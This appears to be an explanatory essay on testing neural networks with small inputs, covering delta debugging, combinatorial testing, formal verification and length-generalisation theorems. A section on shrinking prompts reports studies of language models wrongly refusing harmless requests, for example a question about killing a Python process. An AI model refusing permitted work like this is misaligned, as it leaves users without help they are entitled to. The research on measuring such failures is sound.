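Feucht and colleagues found a more compact mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Twenty-eight neurons in one layer do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%.

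The 28 neurons form groups that calculate the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each remainder fits several possible sums. For example, 4, 9, 14 and 19 all have remainder 4 when divided by 5, but they have different remainders when divided by 20. Like the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, each group detects only a partial pattern, but together the groups add correctly across many kinds of question.

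The remainders this mechanism uses, on division by numbers up to 100, can't distinguish 14 from 114. When the researchers copied the internal result of a months question into an addition problem, the model sometimes ranked 114 above 14. The model must get the hundreds digit some other way in ordinary addition, but the researchers don't explain how. They caution that the mechanism may be specific to this model.

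Finding one reliable mechanism doesn't establish that a network always uses it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone and found several such sets with little overlap. A network could therefore use different mechanisms to succeed on short and long inputs.

### Where each view predicts failures

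If a network has learned one rule and uses it throughout, its failures should resemble those of written code. A mistake in the rule should cause a failure on some short input, and correcting it should also remove failures on long inputs that have the same cause. Replacing one name with another, or symbols with words, should make little difference.

Some failures might still occur only on long inputs, but they should begin where those inputs exceed a limit, such as the precision of an estimate or the range of distances seen in training. A small transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes seems to fail this way. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate street map in its internal activity, but when the destination was twice as far away as in training, the model's representation of the taxi's position became too weak and it began to make illegal turns.

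A general rule can also fail because a network calculates with imprecise quantities. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a language model's internal states form clusters around the ten digits as it adds several numbers, and that errors are common between clusters. Such errors should depend on how close a calculation comes to a boundary between clusters, and both short and long sums can come close.

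If a network's behaviour is instead a patchwork of heuristics and memorised exceptions, failures should occur at every size and depend heavily on particular tokens and wording. Success on every input of one size would then be weak evidence of success at the next size. Short counterexamples should still be easy to find, because faults scattered across all sizes will almost certainly affect some short inputs. So it could be true that most faulty networks fail on some small case. But if developers retrained such a network until it passed every short test, many of its failures on longer inputs would probably remain, because they have different causes.

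## Measuring the size of an input to a neural network

Alloy measures the size of a case by its number of objects, and this works well as a scope for four reasons. Every case has a size, and only finitely many cases fall below any bound. A tool can feasibly check every case of the smallest sizes. A large case that fails also usually contains a smaller case that fails. A scope for neural networks would need all four properties.

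The hardest requirement to meet is that a model that fails on large inputs should also fail on small ones. Suppose a tester sorts every possible input alphabetically and checks the first billion. This ranks every input and lets the tester choose how much computation to use. But a model that fails on an input beginning with "z" need not fail on any input beginning with "a", so finding no failures would be almost no evidence about the inputs further down the list.

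### Length in tokens

The size of an input can be measured by its length in tokens. Every input then has a size, and only finitely many inputs fall below any given bound, but the time needed to check them all rises too quickly as the bound increases. The table is based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a rate of a million inputs per second, which is optimistic for a large model.

| Length in tokens | Inputs of that length | Time to run them all |
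|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |

A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Because this number is finite, checking every input is possible in principle, but no computer could ever do it.

Symmetry breaking hardly helps, because tokens aren't interchangeable the way Alloy's objects are. Replacing "now" with "not", for example, usually changes the right answer. Even a proof that a model treats a thousand first names alike would eliminate only about 8% of the four-token inputs, because most of them contain no first name.

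### Shrinking a failing input

A tester can check whether failures on long inputs also occur on shorter ones by shortening the failing inputs and testing them again. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this process with an algorithm called delta debugging.

The algorithm cuts the failing input in half and tests each half. If one fails, it keeps that half and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into four pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the input with each piece removed. Whenever a shorter version fails, the algorithm continues from that version. If none fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, down to single characters. It stops when deleting any single character makes the failure disappear, and the result is called "1-minimal".

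Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when a user printed it. Delta debugging reduced the page to one line in 57 tests, and then reduced that line to the tag `<SELECT>`. It also cut the user's 95 mouse and keyboard actions to three, and shortened a C program that crashed a compiler from 755 characters to 77.

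Some inputs that crash a program cannot be made small. When Zeller fed random characters to standard Unix programs, one crashing input shrank from a million characters to a single letter. But the program FLEX crashed only on inputs of 2,121 or more characters, because they had to overflow a block of memory.

A shrunken input may also trigger a different fault. Zeller started with a 1,000-character input that crashed the formatting program NROFF. It shrank to two or three characters when any crash counted as the same failure, but more than fifty remained when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program.

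A 1-minimal input isn't necessarily the smallest. It could contain a useless pair of brackets if deleting either bracket alone makes the input invalid. Finding the smallest failing part of an *n*-character input could take about 2ⁿ tests, while delta debugging never needs more than *n*² + 3*n*. *AutoDiDact* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the units the algorithm deletes. If the algorithm deletes whole tokens, the result is 1-minimal only over tokens.

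Successful shrinking is more informative about the small-scope hypothesis than unsuccessful shrinking. A failing input that shrinks to eight characters proves that a counterexample of that size exists. If an input doesn't shrink, a short counterexample made of different characters could still exist.

### Shrinking prompts

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to prompts that language models wrongly refuse to answer. They tested six models, including GPT-5, and used another model to judge whether each response was a refusal. The question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" shrank to the word "kill". Prompts in their two collections averaged 8 and 18 words, and the fragments they list as examples have one to four words. Shrinking a prompt took an average of about 11 model calls in one collection and 18 in the other.

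Fragments this short would nearly fit within a scope small enough to check exhaustively, but many of them are no longer counterexamples. The property being checked is that a model answers harmless requests, and a fragment such as "a hacking attempt on" isn't a request.

Adding text to a failing prompt can also make the failure disappear. When Zhou and colleagues built 352 new harmless prompts around single fragments, Qwen3-30B refused only 30% of them. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions of AI agents' skills, assumes that a text which passes its test will still pass with more text added. Refusals don't behave this way. If they did, a 1-minimal prompt would contain no smaller failing prompt. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a fragment may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt does.

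Rewording the fragment alone stopped 86% of the refusals in the collection with shorter prompts, but only 52% in the collection with longer prompts, where other words may also have contributed to the refusals.

Some behaviour needs much more text. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a set of worked examples that taught models to translate programming requests into logical formulas. They kept a cut only if the model still produced the same formulas. Across six models, they removed an average of 65% of the 1,749 characters, leaving about 600. Even the largest reduction left 222 characters, and there are far too many possible inputs of that length to check them all. However, the experiment preserved correct behaviour, and failures may need less text.

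A failure caused by length itself can't be reproduced with a short input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is told that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and correctly answers that x3 is 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted, the model replies that it doesn't know the value of x2. The effect varies by model, and GPT-4o still added three variables correctly every time with 30,000 spaces in the prompt.

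*LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One agent had to find all the products in a catalogue that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although there were more products to check. A tester could imitate this with a catalogue of six products that the agent reads five at a time. But *LOCA-bench* attributes the mistake to the length of the tool's output, so the agent might not make it with such a small catalogue.

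### Turns, steps and output length

Another possible scope for a chatbot is the number of turns in a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The average score of 15 models fell from 90% with the complete instructions to 65% in the conversations, and the drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. This suggests that many such failures can be found in conversations with few turns. But limiting conversations to two turns saves almost no work, because either turn can be as long as a book.

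Compositional depth, the number of dependent steps in a task, has the same weakness. The question about x3 takes two steps with or without the 25,000 spaces, yet only one version passes. Depth also depends on the method, since two people may multiply 17 by 24 in different numbers of steps. A request for a poem has no definite depth. The measure works better within a family of generated problems, where a tester can list every problem with two steps and small numbers.

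Output length resembles the length of a trace, but the tester learns it only after running the model. A model can list every number up to 10,000 in response to a very short prompt and give a single word in response to a very long one. A limit on output length therefore doesn't limit the number of prompts.

A language model's output also adds to the length of its input. The model generates one token at a time, and its input for each token is the prompt plus everything it has generated so far. A mistake at the 500th token of an answer is therefore a mistake on an input that includes the prompt and the previous 499 tokens.

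### The number of interacting conditions

Counting the conditions that must combine to cause a failure worked well for ordinary software, where no failure in the studies needed more than six. To apply this measure to machine learning, a tester lists features of the input and divides each into a few ranges. An input with *k* features contains "*k* choose *t*" combinations of *t* values, as defined in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023). Twelve features with three ranges each give 594 possible pairs of values, and every input contains 66 of them.

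Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used these combinations to compare data sets. Slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) workshop describe one of their examples, detecting aircraft in images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California performed worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images showed no such drop on southern ones. The amount of training data can't explain this difference, so the researchers looked at which pairs of values appeared in one set but not the other. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of coverage to choose harder test sets of handwritten digits.

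One test containing a combination can expose a deterministic software fault, but one training example containing it may have no effect on a network. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that testers should also measure how often each combination occurs.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) directly test whether small combinations are enough. They studied four models, with up to eight billion weights, that answer questions about images. They changed each image in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the text of each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They then tried all 400 pairings.

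Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the 1,500 questions correctly both in their original form and after each change was made alone. It failed on 28.7% of these for at least one pair of changes. The newer Qwen3-VL failed on 25.8% of 658 such questions. These failures can't be reduced to a single change. In one case, a slight blur and a few altered letters together changed the answer from "Black" to "Brown", though neither did so alone.

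Trying all 400 pairings takes a lot of computation, so Wan and Wang also tested a shortcut from software testing. They treated the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change as four conditions. They then needed only 25 tests to cover every pair of values from different conditions. If every failure depended on only two conditions, these tests would find all the affected questions. On average, the tests found 53% of them for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. In the software studies, two conditions were enough to trigger 62% to 97% of failures.

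The comparison is rough, because the number of conditions depends on how the tester divides up the input. If "blur at strength one" counts as a single condition, each of these failures needs only two conditions, but covering every pair then takes all 400 tests.

Small combinations are more useful for predicting average performance. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied up to two changes at a time to images or text, and used the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. Their estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's results, because fewer than 0.6% of the pairings failed for the two Qwen models, so an estimate of the average can be nearly right while missing the failures that affect a quarter of the questions.

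Nobody can list every relevant feature of an ordinary text prompt, and covering all combinations of the listed features leaves the unlisted ones untested. A tool called DeepCT covers combinations of active neurons instead, but according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), this can take a lot of computation for large networks.

### Distance from a reference input

Robustness checks start from a reference input with a known answer and examine the inputs close to it. Small changes shouldn't alter the answer, so the tester also knows the correct output for those nearby inputs.

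For text, the distance can be the number of replaced tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 50 million variants with one token replaced, and checking them all takes 50 seconds at a million inputs per second. Replacing two tokens gives 1.25 × 10¹⁵ variants, which would take 40 years to check. Checking every single-token replacement is therefore practical even for a long prompt, but it covers only inputs close to that prompt.

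Images have far more close neighbours. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10³⁷⁴ variants in which no pixel changes by more than one level of brightness, so a complete check has to analyse whole sets of images at once.

Testing only the most distant variants can miss failures in closer ones. In Wan and Wang's experiment, some questions passed every change applied alone and all 25 pairings at maximum strength. Of these, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some weaker pairing. One reason is that typing errors of different strengths could affect different letters, so a weaker change wasn't always part of a stronger one.

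### When the same input can pass and fail

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and most chatbots then choose one at random according to those probabilities. The same input can therefore pass on one run and fail on another, so a check has to cover repeated runs as well as different inputs. Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the drop in performance in their conversations to larger differences between runs of the same task.

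Always choosing the most probable token removes sampling randomness, but results can still vary between runs. Wan and Wang used this method throughout, yet only about 90% of the Qwen models' failures recurred when they reran the same inputs. Of the matching inputs that had passed, fewer than 1% failed on the rerun. Small rounding differences could explain these changes if two answers were almost equally probable.

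Variation also complicates delta debugging, because a lucky pass can make the algorithm keep unneeded text. Alfageeh and colleagues reran each successful reduction and rejected it if the result changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) used repeated runs and statistical checks to shrink failing tests of a mobile robot and a lift controller. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because they contained fewer irrelevant sources of variation.

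If the answer is a single token, a tester who can see the network's probabilities can get the chance of every possible answer from one run. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible answers by 50,000, so for longer answers the tester usually has to estimate the chance of failure from samples.

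## Exhaustive checks of small neural networks

Some trained models have so few possible inputs, or such a simple structure, that a check can cover every input within a bound. Such a check can find errors that an ordinary test set misses.

### Scoring a model on every small relation

Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties*, trained models to recognise 16 properties of relations written in Alloy. Each model received a relation as a grid with a zero or one for each possible link, and had to decide whether it had a given property. For each property, Alloy listed all the relations within a small scope that had it, leaving out most of those that differed from another only in the names of their elements. The researchers added an equal number of random relations without the property, then trained the models on part of this collection and tested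 them on the rest.

All six kinds of model tested, including a small neural network, scored well. After training on 1% of the examples for partial orders, the neural network classified 99% of the others correctly.

Usman and colleagues could score one kind of model, the decision tree, on all 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) relations on seven elements. A decision tree reaches a verdict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which here checks whether one link is present. Each route to the verdict "yes" is a list of links that must be present or absent, so the tree can be written as a Boolean formula. Combining it with a formula for "the relation lacks the property" gives a new formula whose solutions are exactly the relations that the tree wrongly accepts. A program called a model counter can count or closely estimate these solutions without listing them.

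The table shows results for trees trained on 10% of the examples. Precision is the share of accepted relations that have the property, and recall is the share of relations with the property that the tree accepts. An antisymmetric relation never links two different elements in both directions. A partial order, as defined in this study, is antisymmetric and transitive, and a preorder is reflexive and transitive.

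| Property | Whole space | Precision, test set | Precision, whole space | Recall, test set | Recall, whole space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric (5 elements) | 2²⁵ | 98.71% | 50.98% | 99.57% | 22.41% |
| Partial order (6 elements) | 2³⁶ | 99.36% | 0.68% | 99.90% | 34.35% |
| Preorder (7 elements) | 2⁴⁹ | 99.85% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 51.80% |

The balance of the test set explains almost all of the fall in precision, though Usman and colleagues concluded that the trees had probably learned patterns that don't hold outside the training data. Half of the test relations were partial orders, compared with only about one in 8,300 of all relations on six elements. The tree wrongly accepted about 0.6% of the relations that weren't partial orders, on both the test set and the whole space. That meant about six wrong acceptances for every thousand correct ones on the test set, but more than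 400 million wrong acceptances and fewer than three million correct ones on the whole space.

Recall fell because Alloy's symmetry breaking had removed most of the renamed copies of each positive example. Removing them is harmless when Alloy checks a claim, but a decision tree treats every link as a separate input. The tree therefore learned to accept the versions that Alloy had kept and rejected most of the others. A tree trained on examples that included the renamed copies had 99.92% recall for partial orders on the whole space.

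All these whole-space scores are for decision trees. The neural network did about as well on the test sets, but nobody counted its errors on the whole space.

### Running every input

The network trained on modular addition takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A computer can run all 113² = 12,769 possible pairs almost instantly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It first memorised the answers, but eventually learned a general rule and became almost perfectly accurate on the remaining pairs too. The training and test pairs together cover every possible input, because the network has no token for 113 or any larger number. A complete check therefore neither depends on the small-scope hypothesis nor provides evidence for it.

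In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They ran every network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. A network with that accuracy fails on about 13,000 sequences, but a random test of 1,000 sequences would have a 45% chance of missing them all.

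Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, but testers can try every token in its vocabulary. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training, so it can include tokens that the training text rarely contains, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched for these undertrained tokens. They ranked all of a model's tokens using the numbers the model had learned for them, then asked the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. They found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Yuxi Li and colleagues tested more than 180,000 tokens from three vocabularies on tasks such as repetition and spelling.

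A sweep like this tests every token, but only in one slot of one prompt. A model that can repeat every token may still mishandle pairs of tokens or fail at other tasks. But an undertrained token can also disrupt longer texts that contain it, so the small-scope hypothesis seems reasonable for this kind of fault.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Running every input soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues therefore examined how their networks find the largest number, and used what they learned to prove a minimum accuracy with much less calculation.

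The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so the correct answer has only a narrow lead over 49.

Attention produces a weighted average, so a sequence with many different numbers behaves like a mixture of simpler sequences. Each simpler sequence has the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and uses at most one other number from it. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on all of these simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. This resembles a small-model theorem in which the scope is the number of different values. A network that fails on a sequence of four different numbers must also fail on some sequence with at most three.

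The table compares this proof with running every input, and with a still shorter proof that relies on a fuller account of the mechanism.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the fuller account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the gap widens as sequences get longer. Going from four numbers to ten multiplies the number of possible sequences by 69 billion, but the number of operations in the second method by only about six.

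But the result is weaker, because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever it can't show that the network gets it right. A proved accuracy of 95.31% therefore means at most 4.69% of sequences fail. It doesn't identify the failures or show that any property holds for every input.

The shortest proofs give weaker guarantees because they replace parts of the network with simple approximations, then assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks had one layer, which contained only attention, so the method may work much worse on larger ones.

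They also found that the copying was often unreliable for numbers below about 7. This is probably because all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000, so the training data included few such cases. The smallest cases, which programmers tend to try first, may be the rarest in a network's training data.

### Solvers for continuous regions

Many networks take measurements such as distances and speeds, which can have any value in a range, so a check has to cover a continuous region. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output. A verifier must either prove that every input in the region leads to an acceptable output or return a counterexample.

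Most of these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the set of neurons receiving positive numbers is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and standard methods can handle it. But each neuron has two cases, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. One reason, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), is that the solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

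Its main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system uses 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Current verifiers combine splitting into cases with fast estimates of the range of each neuron. Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). The claim to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges only shows that the sum is at most 2. But if *x* is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs zero, and the sum is again at most 1. Checking these two cases proves the claim for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

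A better estimate can avoid the split. The line (*x* + 1)/2 is never below the first neuron's output, and (1 − *x*)/2 is never below the second's. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the claim. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how tools pass such lines through a whole network and adjust their slopes to get tighter limits.

These methods have made the ACAS Xu checks routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. A query pairs a network with a specification. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on ACAS Xu and five other sets of queries.

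| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
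| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every query about VGG16, but only 62% of those about transformers with two or three layers and under 80,000 weights. Each VGG16 query covers small changes to one photograph, and in some only one pixel varies. The organisers of the transformer queries had also removed the easy ones, so the percentages partly reflect the choice of queries.

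A proof about one photograph covers infinitely many variants of it but no other photographs. The queries about control systems are closer to an Alloy check, because they cover every state of the system within fixed limits, though all of those networks are tiny.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then be less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate fairly large changes to small colour images, correctly classified only 57% of the unchanged images. The verifier could prove that 35% of all the images would still be classified correctly after any such change.

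Checking whether a ReLU network can reach a bad output is NP-complete, so it is as hard in general as SAT. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether it ever reaches a bad region.

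### How far to trust a verifier

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" is harder to check. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as proved, 77 more than the competition's winner. It received no penalty for these, but the judges marked ten of its answers to other queries as incorrect. The judges can detect a false verdict of "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the right answer. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

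Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The judges marked none of its answers as incorrect.

Rounding is a problem for all of these tools. The mathematics behind them usually assumes exact numbers, but computers run most networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, even if done twice, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers.

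Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, so LeCates and Wu say that the verifiers' guarantees hold only up to rounding error. The competition's judges tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether a borderline counterexample passes may still depend on how the software runs the network.

A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, even in a "continuous" region. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so five inputs in that range have more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. A verifier covers all of them, but usually for an idealised network with exact arithmetic. Running a modular addition network on all 12,769 input pairs covers far fewer inputs, but it checks the rounded calculation that the network performs, at least on that computer.

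Binarized networks avoid much of this problem by restricting weights and internal signals to +1 and −1. A neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 can output +1 exactly when at least two of its three inputs match their weights. Conditions like this translate exactly into Boolean formulas, so a model counter can count the inputs on which a network fails. Usman and colleagues credit Teodora Baluta and colleagues with introducing this kind of counting for binarized networks in 2019, and note that it would allow scores over the whole input space, like those for decision trees. Unlike a single counterexample, a count shows whether a network fails on one variant of an image or on half of them.

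But simple signals don't make a large network easy to check. No tool in the 2026 competition proved any of the 45 queries about the traffic-sign classifiers. The winner found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine undecided.

### Properties without a formal statement

All these checks need a precise statement of what the network should do. For preorders, an Alloy formula provides one, and "return the largest number" is just as clear. Gross and colleagues say their approach applies to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but for many properties of language models nobody has written one.

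One set of queries in the 2026 competition was about a chatbot's duty to disclose that it isn't human. It used a network with about 4,000 weights that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each question and several rewordings into lists of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers each. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains all the rewordings. These and similar queries about medical questions totalled 1,080, and two tools solved them all, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

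But the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any real sentence. And even if the network recognises every such question, the chatbot might not answer truthfully.

A proof of honesty would need much more. Roughly, honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false. A formal version would have to define which sentences in an answer are assertions, since a character's lie in a story isn't the chatbot's own. It would also have to define what each assertion means in context and how the numbers inside the network determine what it believes. None of these has an accepted formula. A computer could run a model on every two-token prompt, but without such formulas it couldn't determine which answers were honest.

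Testers could use a second model to judge the answers. An exhaustive check would then prove that the judge approved every answer, but some of those answers may be dishonest in ways the judge failed to detect.

Narrower properties are easier to formalise. For example, "the answer never contains this password" is a precise condition on the output, so a checker can recognise every violation. The difficulty is then the number of prompts it would have to cover.

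## Theorems on whether short inputs determine a transformer's behaviour

A cutoff theorem could reduce that number, because nobody would have to check prompts longer than the cutoff. Such theorems for distributed systems are proved by deleting processes from a large counterexample. Those for transformers are proved by deleting tokens from a long string, or by replacing it with a shorter one that has the same effect.

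Most of these theorems are about whether two models, such as a trained transformer and a correct one, give the same output on every string.

### Length complexity

For models up to a given size, the length complexity is the smallest *N* such that any two models that differ on some string also differ on one of at most *N* tokens. Comparing two such models on every string of up to *N* tokens therefore shows whether they agree on all strings.

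*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) introduced length complexity, which is how long the training strings must be before a learner can identify a rule that is right at every length. The learner sees the correct answer for every string up to some length, tries rules from the simplest to the most complex, and returns the first one that fits. Once the strings reach the length complexity, no wrong rule that is the same size as the correct one or smaller can fit.

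Finite automata are an easy case. They read a string one letter at a time and move between a fixed set of states. If two automata with at most *c* states each differ on any string, they differ on one of at most 2*c* − 2 letters. Checking all strings of up to 18 letters is therefore enough to compare two ten-state automata.

Each size has a length complexity because only finitely many models have that size, but it may be impossible to calculate. Chen and colleagues proved that an algorithm can calculate an upper bound on the length complexity exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two models in the class are equivalent, meaning they agree on every string.

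The proof first shows that, given a bound on string length, one can decide whether two models are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can list all pairs of models up to a certain size and discard the equivalent pairs. One then tests each remaining pair on longer and longer strings until the outputs differ, as they eventually must. The length complexity is the length of the longest string needed to tell any of these pairs apart.

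Context-free grammars, which describe the syntax of most programming languages, have no computable bound on the length of input needed to tell two of them apart, because no algorithm can decide whether two given grammars are equivalent.

### C-RASP, a language for what transformers compute

Deciding whether transformers have a computable bound requires a precise description of what they can compute. C-RASP is a small programming language for this purpose. A program is a list of statements, each of which is true or false at each position in a string. A statement can test the current letter or combine other statements with "and", "or" and "not". It can also count the positions so far at which another statement is true, then add, subtract and compare such counts. The program accepts a string if its last statement is true at the last position.

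An example in Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, accepts strings of brackets that balance and never nest more than four deep. Here it is in a slightly more readable notation, where `#open` and `#close` are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far:

```
lower    := #open - #close >= 0
upper    := #open - #close <= 4
bounded  := lower and upper
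always   := bounded at every position so far
balanced := #open = #close
accept   := always and balanced
```

The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so `balanced` is true at the end. But the difference is −1 after the third bracket, so `always` is false from there on and the program rejects the string.

Attention is well suited to counting. A position that attends equally to all positions so far receives an average, which can give the share of those positions at which some statement is true. Comparing these shares is equivalent to comparing counts. In 2025 Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved that C-RASP can express exactly what can be expressed by transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

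The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another, and it corresponds to the number of layers in the transformer. The bracket program has depth two because `always` means that the number of positions where `bounded` fails is zero, and `bounded` also relies on counts.

### No computable bound from two layers up

Yang and colleagues proved that length complexity has no computable bound even for C-RASP programs of depth two. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

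Given any polynomial equation, the idea is to write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. The equation can be broken into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*. The number of times the letter `x` occurs in the string represents the value of *x*, so the program can check *x* + *y* = *z* by comparing three counts.

Multiplication takes more work, because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The string instead has to lay out the product as repeated blocks. For 3 × 2 = 6, it is:

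```
xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y
```

The spaces are only for readability. There are three `x`s and two `y`s, and each `y` comes with one block of `z`s as long as the run of `x`s, so there are six `z`s. The capital letters let the program check the length of each block. At every `y`, the number of `z`s so far minus the number of `Z`s so far must equal the number of `x`s. At every `Y`, the numbers of `z`s and `Z`s so far must be equal. The program uses a few more counts to check that the letters are in the right order.

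The full string contains one such segment for each small equation, with a separator between segments. The program also requires each variable to have the same count in every segment that uses it. It therefore accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution.

This program and one that rejects everything differ exactly on the strings that encode solutions. A computable bound would therefore let us decide whether the equation has a solution, which is impossible.

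Even a simple equation can have a very large smallest solution. The smallest positive whole-number solution of *x*² = 61*y*² + 1 is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980. A C-RASP program for this equation is short, but every string it accepts has more than three quintillion letters, because one letter has to occur *x*² times.

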